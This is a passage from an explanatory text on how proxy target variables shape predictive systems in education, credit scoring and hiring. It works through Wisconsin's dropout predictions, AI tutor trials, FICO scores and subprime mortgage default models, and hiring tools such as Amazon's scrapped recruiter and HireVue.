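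This does not show that the system failed. The comparison included only 1,888 students near the line, too few to distinguish a gain of 5 points from none. A true gain of that size would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison also measured only the effect of the label, and counsellors who read the scores might have helped students on both sides of the line. Still, after nearly a decade, the state had only weak evidence that its predictions had helped anyone graduate, even though it had good evidence that it could predict who would drop out.

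Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere also had discouraging results. In one trial of 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students, about half the schools introduced a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer students who were often absent, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether more students would graduate.

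### Why a good prediction may not help

The Wisconsin system ranks students by risk, which stands in for their need for help. But as with the patients in the nursing programme, those at greatest risk aren't necessarily those whom help would benefit most. For a student with features x, the benefit is

P(graduates | x, helped) − P(graduates | x, not helped)

Suppose tutoring would raise one student's chance of graduating from 20% to 22%, and another's from 60% to 75%. Even with perfect predictions of risk, a school that gave its only tutoring place to the student least likely to graduate would choose the first, although the second would gain over seven times as much.

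A prediction is also useless if nobody acts on it or the school has no effective help to offer. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that Wisconsin's schools may have lacked the guidance and money to give labelled students useful help. The labels may even harm students. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student whose schools probably regarded her as high risk, objected to them in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), saying, "You're not even giving them a chance." Nobody has measured whether the labels lowered teachers' expectations.

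If help works, it can make an accurate system look inaccurate. A student flagged as likely to drop out may get a mentor and graduate, and the records will then show a false alarm. An administrator who judged the system by its AUC would count this success against it.

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each student. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores, then tested both on about 40,000 students. Of the 11% of students whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those whom the model without individual data ranked as most at risk.

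The full model was therefore better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to 11% of the 40,000 students produces about 220 extra graduates whichever model chooses the students. This argument depends on help working equally well for the students chosen by each model, which the study could not establish. Choosing by school also misses students who struggle at successful schools. The full model gave about 10% of the test group less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the model that used only facts about schools did not place them in the high-risk group.

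Choosing schools rather than students makes other kinds of help possible, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers warn that the approach might not suit places with less segregated schools or a different population, such as New York City.

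Results can be better when a prediction comes with a definite programme of help. In their account of automated decisions, Liu, Coston and their colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used data on students' progress to decide whom to contact and how to help. Graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the advice and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

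### AI tutors and success during practice

Teachers usually take correct answers to practice problems as a sign of learning. That is reasonable when students do the work themselves, but if a chatbot supplies answers, the share that are correct partly measures the chatbot's ability.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied roughly 1,000 high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some could use GPT-4 much as they liked, some had a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and the rest had no AI. Students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI, according to a summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). A school using practice results to choose between unrestricted access and no AI would have chosen unrestricted access, even though it left students worse at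 mathematics.

The version that gave hints avoided much of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that its users did not necessarily learn more than students without AI. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports a smaller trial of 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs, some of whom had an AI tutor. The tutor raised homework marks but had no significant effect on exam results.

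Other trials have found gains in learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the learning platform Eedi, tested a model trained for teaching on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked each message and could rewrite it. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2% of new problems in later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. The result is encouraging for AI under close supervision, but it doesn't show how pupils would do if tutors didn't check the messages.

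In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use an ordinary chatbot. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the first gap, since students in the AI group broke the test rules more often, but nobody broke them in the second session.

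Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), so the harm Bastani and colleagues found is not typical. But the average combines very different tools, and some studies compared AI with another kind of teaching rather than with ordinary study.

How students use the chatbot seems to explain part of the variation. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations and separated those who asked for explanations from those who had the AI write for them. While AI was available, graders rated the second group's essays 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when these students wrote unaided, their essays were 0.14 standard deviations below those of students without AI. But only 9% of the AI users, probably about seven people, had relied on it purely to do the work.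 They had also chosen to use it that way, so they might have learned less in any case.

Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as withholding answers or requiring students to take notes. The steering raised later test scores in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and made no clear difference to what students learned in the other two.

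A chatbot's effect on learning also depends on how long students study. Students in the American experiment had a fixed period to study, and nearly all used it, but at home they can stop when they finish early. If a chatbot raised what a student learned per hour by 20% but halved the hours, the student would learn 40% less overall. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* reports that students on a commercial mathematics platform spent less time on problems after ChatGPT appeared and learned less from them. The study used data on millions of interactions but had no random assignment. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes discuss, those who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the exam losses associated with AI. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well.

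These experiments used older chatbots, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer ones can probably explain more clearly, but they can also complete more of the work on their own, so practice results are now even less informative about the student. Schools can check what students have learned by testing them without AI, which is far easier than finding out whether a rejected applicant would have made a good doctor. But a test after a week doesn't measure what students will remember after a year. An unaided exam also doesn't measure how well students work with AI, if a school wants them to learn that too.

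## Creditworthiness measured by default

Loan repayment is much easier to measure than student learning because lenders have a record of every payment. But lenders use these records to judge the broader question of how far they can trust a person with credit. In the United States they mostly rely on credit scores. The Fair Isaac Corporation launched the best-known one, the FICO score, in 1989, and its main rival, VantageScore, dates from 2006. Both scores use data from three credit bureaus, private companies to which lenders report how customers are repaying.

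### How a credit score is built

The scoring companies keep their models secret, but Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, describe the general design.

1. **Define default.** The usual definition is a payment at least 90 days late on any debt.
2. **Choose a time window.** The developer picks a past date and checks who defaulted in the following eight quarters. In Albanesi and Vamossy's data, from a panel of a million American households, 18.4% did.
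3. **Collect the credit files as they stood on that date.** A file lists a person's loans, balances, credit limits, late payments and recent applications for credit, but not income or savings.
4. **Fit a model and convert its predictions into points.** The companies say that payment history explains about 35% of the variation in scores, amounts owed 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of loan types 10% each.
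5. **Set a cut-off.** Each lender decides which scores are high enough for which loans.

Credit scores usually follow the logarithm of the odds that a person will not default. If a score of 600 means odds of 4 to 1, and every 50 points doubles the odds, then 650 means 8 to 1, or an 11% chance of default, and 700 means 16 to 1, or about 6%.

The cut-off depends on the lender's profits as well as on the applicant. If a lender earns $400 when a customer repays and loses $2,000 when one defaults, it breaks even at repayment odds of 5 to 1, which is a score of about 616. If it could recover another $500 from each defaulter, the break-even score would fall to about 595. An applicant with a score of 605 would then be approved instead of rejected, without having changed.

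The industry also sorts scores into five bands. The table shows how many people in each band defaulted between 2006 and 2016, according to Albanesi and Vamossy.

| Band | Score | Share of borrowers | Share who defaulted within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | 300–499 | 6.0% | 68% |
| Subprime | 500–600 | 20.1% | 44% |
| Near prime | 601–660 | 14.0% | 22% |
| Prime | 661–780 | 36.3% | 6% |
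| Super prime | 781–850 | 23.6% | 1% |

The scores contain a lot of information about default, but less about default in the distant future, which matters for a thirty-year mortgage. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) cites a finding that FICO scores become about 25% worse at predicting mortgage default over a window of three to five years.

### One borrower and two loans

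Suppose a woman wants to borrow $5,000 over three years. She has $220 a month to spare after her other bills, and she saves whatever is left after the loan payment. One lender offers her 8% annual interest and another offers 30%. A year later, her employer cuts her hours for six months, which leaves her $60 a month to spare.

| | Loan at 8% | Loan at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $157 | $212 |
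| Savings after twelve months | $760 | $93 |
| Shortfall in each bad month | $97 | $152 |
| Result | Pays on time throughout | 90 days late by the fifth bad month |

With the cheaper loan, she covers the shortfall from her savings and still has about $180 when her hours recover. With the more expensive one, she misses a payment in the first bad month and never catches up. The lender would record a default in one case and a good customer in the other, although she has the same job, habits and intentions in both. If her employer had not cut her hours, she would have repaid either loan on time.

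Whether she is labelled a defaulter also depends on how the lender defines default. Even with the more expensive loan, she never falls more than about four months behind, so a lender that counted only payments 180 days late would record no default. Neither would a lender that looked only at the first year of the loan, because her trouble begins in the thirteenth month.

Lenders charge higher rates to people with lower scores, so a low score, like other performative predictions, can help cause the default it predicts. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans and loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults. If 90% of its customers repay, it must charge about 11% interest to break even. But if some customers can't afford that rate and only 85% repay, it must charge about 18%, which even fewer can afford.

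It is hard to tell how often this happens. Among subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2000 to borrowers who had documented their income and assets, Rajan and colleagues' estimates imply that each extra percentage point of interest went with about 26% higher odds of default, after adjusting for credit score and other loan terms. The higher rate may have caused part of that increase, but lenders also charged more to people who worried them for reasons not in the data. To separate the two, a lender would have to offer different rates at random to similar applicants.

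There is better evidence that bad luck matters. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) cites studies that found a shortage of ready cash plays an important part in default, and evidence that recessions hit the earnings of low-income and minority workers harder. A lender has good reason to care about these risks, but they reflect a person's circumstances rather than their honesty.

### Why default models failed on subprime mortgages

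Default also depends on how carefully the lender chose its borrowers. A loan officer may learn that an applicant's job is insecure, or that somebody has inflated the house's valuation. Economists call this *soft information* because nobody outside the bank can verify it, unlike *hard information* such as credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

If a lender stops interviewing applicants, a model fitted to its earlier loans will underestimate default, just as the tutoring agency's model overrated applicants once the agency dropped its trial lessons.

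Rajan and colleagues argue that this happened in the American subprime mortgage market, which served borrowers with weak credit records. Lenders increasingly *securitised* their loans, selling them to investors in large bundles. They sold about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Investors priced the loans on hard information, so a lender that planned to sell a loan had little reason to pay for other information.

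The data cover about 2.9 million securitised loans for home purchases. In 1997 a borrower's FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in interest rates, but by 2006 they explained 50%. In the published version of the study, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) conclude that lenders came to base rates only on the variables they reported to investors, and ignored other information relevant to default.

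To see how this affected predictions, the researchers fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later loans. The predicted rates in the table are calculated from the actual rates and the average errors the researchers report.

| Year of loan | Predicted to default within two years | Actually defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% |
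| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% |

Predicted default rates fell partly because borrowers looked safer on paper, with their average FICO score rising from 603 in 2000 to 636 in 2006. The model underestimated default most for people with low scores and small deposits, who were also the people a loan officer could have learned the most about. Even when the researchers refitted the model every year, its predictions for 2006 were 20.1 percentage points too low for borrowers who had not fully documented their income and assets, and 9.8 points too low for those who had.

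Falling house prices explain a large part of the model's failure in the worst years, but not all of it. They can't explain the errors on loans made up to 2004, because national prices did not fall in the two years after those loans. For later loans, the researchers gave the model the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no lender could have known at the time. This reduced the error from 8.3 to 4.9 points for 2005 loans and from 15.1 to 6.1 points for 2006 loans.

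Another possibility is that selling loans gave lenders cheaper funding, which made riskier customers worth accepting. Rajan and colleagues reply that lenders would then have charged people with the same score a wider range of rates, but the range narrowed. They also found that a model fitted to earlier loans was accurate to within about one point for poorly documented loans made in 1999 and 2000, before most lenders sold most of their loans. Their evidence is still indirect, because nobody can observe the soft information that lenders stopped collecting. If they are right, using more years of historical data would have made the predictions worse, by adding loans from when lenders examined borrowers more closely.

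### The dispute over a score of 620

If selling loans made lenders careless, they should have been more careless with loans that were easier to sell. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* by comparing loans just above and just below a FICO score of 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, had set that score as a guideline in the 1990s, and private investors followed it. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost identical to one with 619, but a loan to the borrower with 621 was easier to sell.

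The study covered more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little documentation, lenders sold more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 had slightly better scores but defaulted more often, by about one percentage point on an average of 5%. Fully documented loans had a similar jump in sales at a score of 600, but no difference in default. This fits the idea that lenders had stopped gathering soft information, which matters less when the paperwork is complete.

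Bubb and Kaufman (2009), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders looked less closely at people above 620, but argue that they would have done so even if they had kept every loan. Investigating an applicant costs roughly the same whatever the score, while the benefit shrinks as the risk of default falls. In their model, an investigation costs c for each dollar lent and exposes a future defaulter with probability s. If x is the applicant's chance of repaying, it saves (1 − x) × s on average, so it is worth doing only when

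x < 1 − c/s

Suppose c is 1 cent and s is 25%. The lender then investigates everyone whose chance of repaying is below 96%. Without investigation, 4% of borrowers at that cutoff would default. Just below it, the lender screens out a quarter of the future defaulters, so the rate falls to about 3%. The default rate therefore jumps at the cutoff even though nobody sells a loan.

The two explanations differ on whether lenders sold a larger *share* of their loans above 620. Keys and colleagues had data only on loans that lenders sold, so the doubling they found could just mean that lenders made twice as many loans there. Bubb and Kaufman had data on nearly 60% of active American mortgages, including loans that lenders kept. Their main sample was loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards. In that sample, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620 but the share sold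 did not, so ease of sale can't explain the jump in default among those loans.

Bubb and Kaufman did find a jump in the share of loans sold in the market that only private investors served. They interpret it as caution, because investors who could not check how well a lender had investigated borrowers had reason to leave the lender holding more of the loans that needed investigation. The two sides also disagree about New Jersey and Georgia, where laws against predatory lending briefly made loans harder to sell. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in default quickly returned after the states repealed those laws, but Bubb and Kaufman consider this compatible with their account.

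The jump at 620 is therefore weak evidence that selling loans caused careless lending, though Rajan and colleagues' findings about changes over time don't depend on that jump. Under either explanation, borrowers with a score of 621 were a worse risk than borrowers with 619 because of how lenders used the score.

### Noisier scores for some applicants

Blattner and Nelson used credit records of 50 million Americans to test whether VantageScore 3.0 predicts default equally well for different groups of mortgage applicants. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and classed applicants in the lowest quarter of estimated income as low-income.

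The researchers first had to find out how rejected applicants would have behaved, and they used two methods. The first relied on applicants' other debts, since more than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan or card. The researchers counted applicants as defaulters if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. Among people who got mortgages, defaulting on these debts was closely correlated with defaulting on the mortgage. On this measure, the score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for those with higher incomes.

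The other method used the regular examinations of how well American banks serve poorer areas. Banks lend more freely just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans then and records three extra defaults, about 30% of the people it would normally have narrowly rejected would default. These borderline borrowers defaulted at similar rates in both groups, 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so the researchers found no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard of risk. They then compared borderline borrowers with average ones to estimate how well the lenders' information predicted default, and calculated that the typical error in the score was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

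Larger errors can lower a group's approval rate even if they are random. Suppose two groups have the same true creditworthiness, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a lender approves anyone whose expected value is at least 1. For one group the score's error has a variance of 0.25, so the lender should credit an applicant with 80% of the score. For the other the variance is 1, and it should credit only half. Applicants in the first group need a score of 1.25, and about 13% of them reach it. Those in the second need a score of 2, which only 8% reach. (If the lender's standard were below the average, the noisier score would raise approvals instead.)

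In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, lenders approve about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. Making the score as precise for minority applicants as for others would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points and close about half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer mistaken rejections. For low-income applicants, the gain would be only 0.8 points, partly because a more precise score would also identify more people who should not get a loan. That estimate is also less certain, because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to this group.

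Neither using separate models for each group nor giving the smaller group more weight in training changed the gap in accuracy much. The score was less accurate for people with few accounts, with an AUC of 0.72 for those with one or two and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Short histories, past defaults and a narrow range of loans were more common among minority and low-income applicants, and such differences in credit files accounted for about half of the gap. In a revision later that year, Blattner and Nelson suggest that the rest of the gap arises because default is inherently harder to predict for people whose incomes are less stable.

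People who can't get loans can't build the records that would make their scores more accurate. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner proposes that lenders approve some people with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology firms already do.

### Can a better model help?

Albanesi and Vamossy are more optimistic about what better statistics can achieve. They trained a machine-learning model on 79 variables from credit files to predict the same outcome as ordinary credit scores, and tested it each time on data from two years later. Its AUC averaged about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for a widely used credit score.

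They then sorted people into bands of the same size as the industry's and found that 41% belonged in a different band from the one their score gave them. This figure includes people who moved only slightly across a boundary, so default rates are more informative. Of the people with near-prime scores, the model placed 38% in the subprime band, and about 35% of them went on to default. It placed 28% in the prime band, and only 7% of them defaulted. Such errors matter because, among credit card applicants of similar age and location, about 17% of subprime borrowers got a card, compared with 34% of prime borrowers.

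The new model improved accuracy most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and generally ranked them higher. It gave less weight than the score does to the length of a person's credit history and to recent applications for credit, which count against people who are new to borrowing. By contrast, in an earlier study of mortgages by Fuster and colleagues, machine learning made predictions more accurate for every group but ranked Black and Hispanic borrowers lower.

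Albanesi and Vamossy's result is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's, although they present it as contrary, because the two studies address different questions. A new model can improve predictions most for people with thin files and still predict better for people with thick ones. The studies do differ on how much the existing score can be improved, since Blattner and Nelson's own machine-learning models did only about as well as that score. One likely reason is that Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied people with credit files in general. Scoring companies may also accept some loss of accuracy to keep their models easy to explain, for example by making sure that a better record never lowers a score.

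Both studies kept the usual definition of default. A better model of that outcome would more accurately predict that the woman with the 30% loan will fall behind, but a lender could not learn from it that she would have repaid at 8%.

### The case for scores, and the rules on them

Even an imperfect score makes decisions more consistent and lets a lender serve customers its staff have never met. Albanesi and Vamossy note that many economists see automated decisions based on scores as a key reason for the growth of American consumer credit since the 1990s. Rajan and colleagues describe research which found that better use of hard information let a subprime car lender turn away the riskiest applicants and offer better terms to the safest.

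Subprime mortgages showed that more lending is not always an improvement. In that market, lenders increasingly treated people with the same score alike between 1997 and 2006, even as their default models became less and less accurate. In Blattner and Nelson's model, lenders who used only the credit score would wrongly reject even more minority and low-income applicants relative to others, so the other information lenders collect can help these applicants. Albanesi and Vamossy cite an official estimate that about 11% of American consumers have no score at all.

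American law mainly regulates what goes into a credit score. As Albanesi and Vamossy described the rules in 2024, scoring companies may use only information from credit reports, and may not use age, location, race, sex, religion, nationality, marital status, salary or occupation. The main statutes are the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Companies must disclose the four most important factors behind their scores, but they do not have to publish evidence of how well the scores predict default. In 2003, however, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study this, and it reported in 2007. A consumer can therefore learn that high balances lowered a score, but not how often people with that score default.

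### Repayment and the borrower's welfare

A lender that predicts repayment perfectly may still make loans that leave its customers worse off. A borrower may skip meals to repay on time, for instance, and the lender will record the loan as a success. Another may default on a small loan that paid for urgent medicine and still be glad to have borrowed the money.

*Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) tries to predict both outcomes, using an experiment with a digital lender in Nigeria. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the lender approved a random selection of new customers regardless of their credit scores, with first loans worth up to about $36. About three months later, researchers asked 1,618 customers about depression and satisfaction with life. Because approval was random, the researchers could estimate how loans affected people the lender would normally have rejected.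 Their wellbeing improved considerably.

The proposed rule approves a customer if

(1 − α) × p + α × w ≥ 0

where p is the predicted profit, w is the predicted effect on the customer's wellbeing, and α is the weight on wellbeing, from 0 to 1. Both predictions are on standardised scales. Suppose α is 0.1. A customer with a predicted profit of −0.2 and a predicted benefit of 2 scores −0.18 + 0.2 = 0.02 and gets the loan. Another with a profit of 0.1 and an effect of −1 scores 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01 and doesn't. A lender interested only in profit would have made both decisions the other way.

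The study estimates that, with α at 0.1, the lender would lose 0.1% of its profit and average customer welfare would rise by 11%. If the lender gave up 1% of its profit, welfare would rise by roughly 61%. Such large gains are possible for so little lost profit because many customers near the cut-off bring the lender almost no profit or loss, so it can choose among them by how much a loan would help them.

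However, the percentages are hard to interpret, because the average predicted effect on welfare was slightly negative at the profit-maximising end of the range, and a percentage gain means little when the starting point is close to zero. The figures come from a simulation on past data, since the lender did not adopt the rule. They cover one lender and only about three months, which is too short to tell whether repeated borrowing becomes a burden. Answers about mood and satisfaction are also a proxy for welfare, and customers might learn to exaggerate their distress if they knew it could get them a loan.

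A lender that scores applicants only on repayment in effect sets α, the weight on welfare, to zero. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut profits by 27% and increase average welfare by almost 300%.

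## Job performance measured by what employers record

An employer has no record that shows directly whether an employee did good work, whereas a lender can look up whether a customer paid. An employee with high sales may leave colleagues to deal with the complaints, and training new staff well may produce nothing that anybody counts. Wang and colleagues call job performance "famously difficult to measure". Employers do keep many related records, and the developer of a hiring model has to pick one as the target variable.

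### Six records that stand in for good work

| Target variable | What it leaves out | Whom it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Everything that happens after the job offer | Capable people of a kind that recruiters used to reject |
| Supervisors' ratings | Work that the supervisor doesn't see or value | People with a harsh or prejudiced supervisor |
| Sales | Courtesy, help for colleagues, and luck in who gets which customers | Good team members, and people with a poor territory |
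| Length of stay | How well people work while they are there | Good workers who leave for a better job or to care for a relative |
| Salary | Any contribution that the employer doesn't pay for | People whom earlier employers underpaid |
| Resemblance to current staff | Ways of doing the job well that current staff don't share | People from unfamiliar colleges or careers |

Past hiring decisions are usually the easiest records to obtain, and they can come from a careful process. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a large American company that hires analysts and consultants. Applicants who pass a first interview have several more, and the hiring team then grades them on technical skills, communication and "cultural fit" before voting. Li and colleagues cite research on elite firms in which one recruiter explained a preference by saying, "She plays squash. Anyone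 who plays squash I love." A model that predicts the team's vote will learn whatever the team takes cultural fit to mean.

A developer can unintentionally build a model that favours applicants who resemble current staff. If most of the successful people in the data share a background, a model can predict success fairly well by recognising that background. An audit of one résumé screener found that the two things it scored most highly were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

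Supervisors' ratings are closer to the work but, like clients' ratings of tutors, they are opinions. If the night-shift supervisor rates everyone harshly, the labels for night workers will be low, and the model may then give low scores to applicants who ask for nights, however well they would have worked.

Sales figures are an attractive measure because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Passi and Barocas imagine an employer who wants personable sales staff, can't say how to measure that, and settles for predicted sales because sales are easier to monitor. But someone who sells a lot can still reduce the company's total sales by being rude to customers and difficult with colleagues. Salary looks like a broader measure, since employers presumably pay more for better work, but using it carries old pay gaps into new decisions, as in Jacobs's example.

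Most of these records also exist only for people the employer hired, so the problem of missing outcomes affects nearly all of them.

### Sales and length of stay pick different people

Suppose a company has two sales vacancies and five applicants, and it can predict perfectly how much each would sell and how long each would stay. Its profit is 20% of sales, before the cost of recruiting and training a replacement for each person who leaves. The last two columns spread that cost over the months the person stays.

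| Applicant | Monthly sales | Months in the job | Monthly profit if a replacement costs £20,000 | Monthly profit if a replacement costs £40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 8 | £3,500 | £1,000 |
| B | £26,000 | 10 | £3,200 | £1,200 |
| C | £20,000 | 20 | £3,000 | £2,000 |
| D | £16,000 | 30 | £2,533 | £1,867 |
| E | £12,000 | 24 | £1,567 | £733 |

A model that ranks people by sales picks A and B, while one that ranks them by length of stay picks D and E. The two selections have no one in common, even though each model predicts its own measure perfectly.

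Which ranking serves the company better depends on the cost of replacing an employee, which neither model includes. If a replacement costs £20,000, A and B are the most profitable pair. If it costs £40,000, C and D are the most profitable, although C is not in the top two for either sales or length of stay. The second model would hire E, who is the least profitable applicant in both cases. The company could combine the two predictions, as the table does, but the result would still leave out how each person treats customers and colleagues.

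### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build software that would find and score job candidates. Dastin (2018) described the project in a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew about it. The team, in Edinburgh, grew to about a dozen people. It built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Some of the sources said the software rated candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products.

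Amazon trained the software on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the software treated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills that nearly every applicant listed, and favoured verbs more typical of male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat particular terms neutrally, but they might still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways.

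People, including Coston, often describe the Amazon case as one where a model learned from past hiring decisions. That is plausible, but Dastin doesn't report what the target variable was. The shortage of women's résumés would not by itself explain the result. If Amazon had hired men and women with similar qualifications at the same rate, a model that predicted hiring probably would not have penalised the word "women's". Either the recorded outcomes were worse for women, or the models scored applicants higher for resembling the typical past applicant, who was a man.

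It is also unclear how much the tool affected real applicants. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Nobody has published how many candidates it scored, or whether anyone missed a job because of it.

Besides being biased, the software often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Removing the bias that made the case famous would still have left Amazon with a tool that couldn't find good engineers. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and kept a much reduced version of the software for chores such as removing duplicate profiles.

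### What vendors' accuracy figures measure

Vendors usually have better evidence for the hiring models they sell than Amazon's team had for its model. Leutner and colleagues report results for six of HireVue's models that score recorded interviews, including models for hiring tutors and flight attendants.

| Job | Target variable | People in initial sample | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales associate | Still employed after a year | 696 | 0.68 |
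| Call-centre reservation sales | Sales | 404 | 0.71 |
| Tutor | Clients' ratings | 6,345 | 0.71 |
| Driver | Safety behaviour | 710 | 0.72 |
| Technology sales representative | Sales | 380 | 0.75 |
| Flight attendant | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.81 |

The lowest figure, 0.68, means the model scores a retail worker who stayed for a year above one who left sooner about 68% of the time. Leutner and colleagues write that values above 0.60 suggest a model can distinguish the two groups "fairly well". They offer no evidence for this standard, as Wang and colleagues point out.

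An employer can't work out from a model's AUC alone how many of its new hires will stay, because that also depends on how many applicants would stay. Suppose the scores of stayers and leavers follow bell curves of the same width, and the employer hires the top fifth of applicants. If half of all applicants would stay a year, a model with an AUC of 0.68 raises the share of stayers among the new hires from 50% to about 72%. If only a tenth would stay, the same model raises it from 10% to about 20%, so about four in five hires still leave within a year.

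It also cannot show whether the people who stayed did the job well. The highest figure in the table is for the model that predicts recruiters' choices, the target furthest from the work, possibly because those choices are more regular than people's later performance. The figures may not hold for all applicants, because the custom models learn from people the employer had already hired. Independent tests can also give worse results than the vendor's own. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a later study found 0.63.

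Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, most of whom work for HireVue, provide more informative evidence in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. They trained models on transcripts of applicants' answers to interview questions, using as labels the scores that trained human raters gave for fifteen qualities, such as composure and dependability. The models' scores correlated with the raters' scores at 0.66 on average. When people took an interview twice, their two scores correlated at 0.72 on average, so the measure was reasonably reliable.

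Liff and colleagues then compared the models' scores with employers' measures of performance for 1,124 people in five organisations. The average correlation was 0.24. If both measures are normally distributed, the higher scorer of two people would be the better performer about 58% of the time. An earlier review of structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers, found a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 60%. The software therefore predicts performance slightly less well than a good human interviewer, but is much cheaper.

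Reporting only how accurately the models predicted the raters' scores would have hidden the gap between 0.66 and 0.24. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because performance measures are noisy and people who got the job probably differ less from one another than applicants do, which lowers the correlation. Liff and colleagues corrected for neither. They also found that scores for supposedly separate qualities correlated with one another at 0.58 on average, which suggests that the models partly measure a general skill at answering interview questions.

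HireVue's *Better hiring science means better hiring results* advertises more than 1,300 validation studies. For an employer choosing a tool, the number of studies matters less than which outcomes they used and how closely those outcomes relate to the job being filled.

### Job tests and the managers who overruled them

The best-known evidence in favour of such tools comes from an online questionnaire rather than an interview. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work, and the test rated each of them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whoever they liked.

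The study measures success by length of stay, which is sensible for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while adjusting for location, date and type of job. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to last a year.

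Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers improved on the test by overruling it. They counted an exception each time a manager hired someone with a worse colour over someone with a better one. For example, if a manager has four green and four yellow applicants and hires one of each, the yellow was hired over three greens, which makes three exceptions. The maximum is eight, from hiring two yellows, so the manager's exception rate is 3/8. The average rate in the study was 22%.

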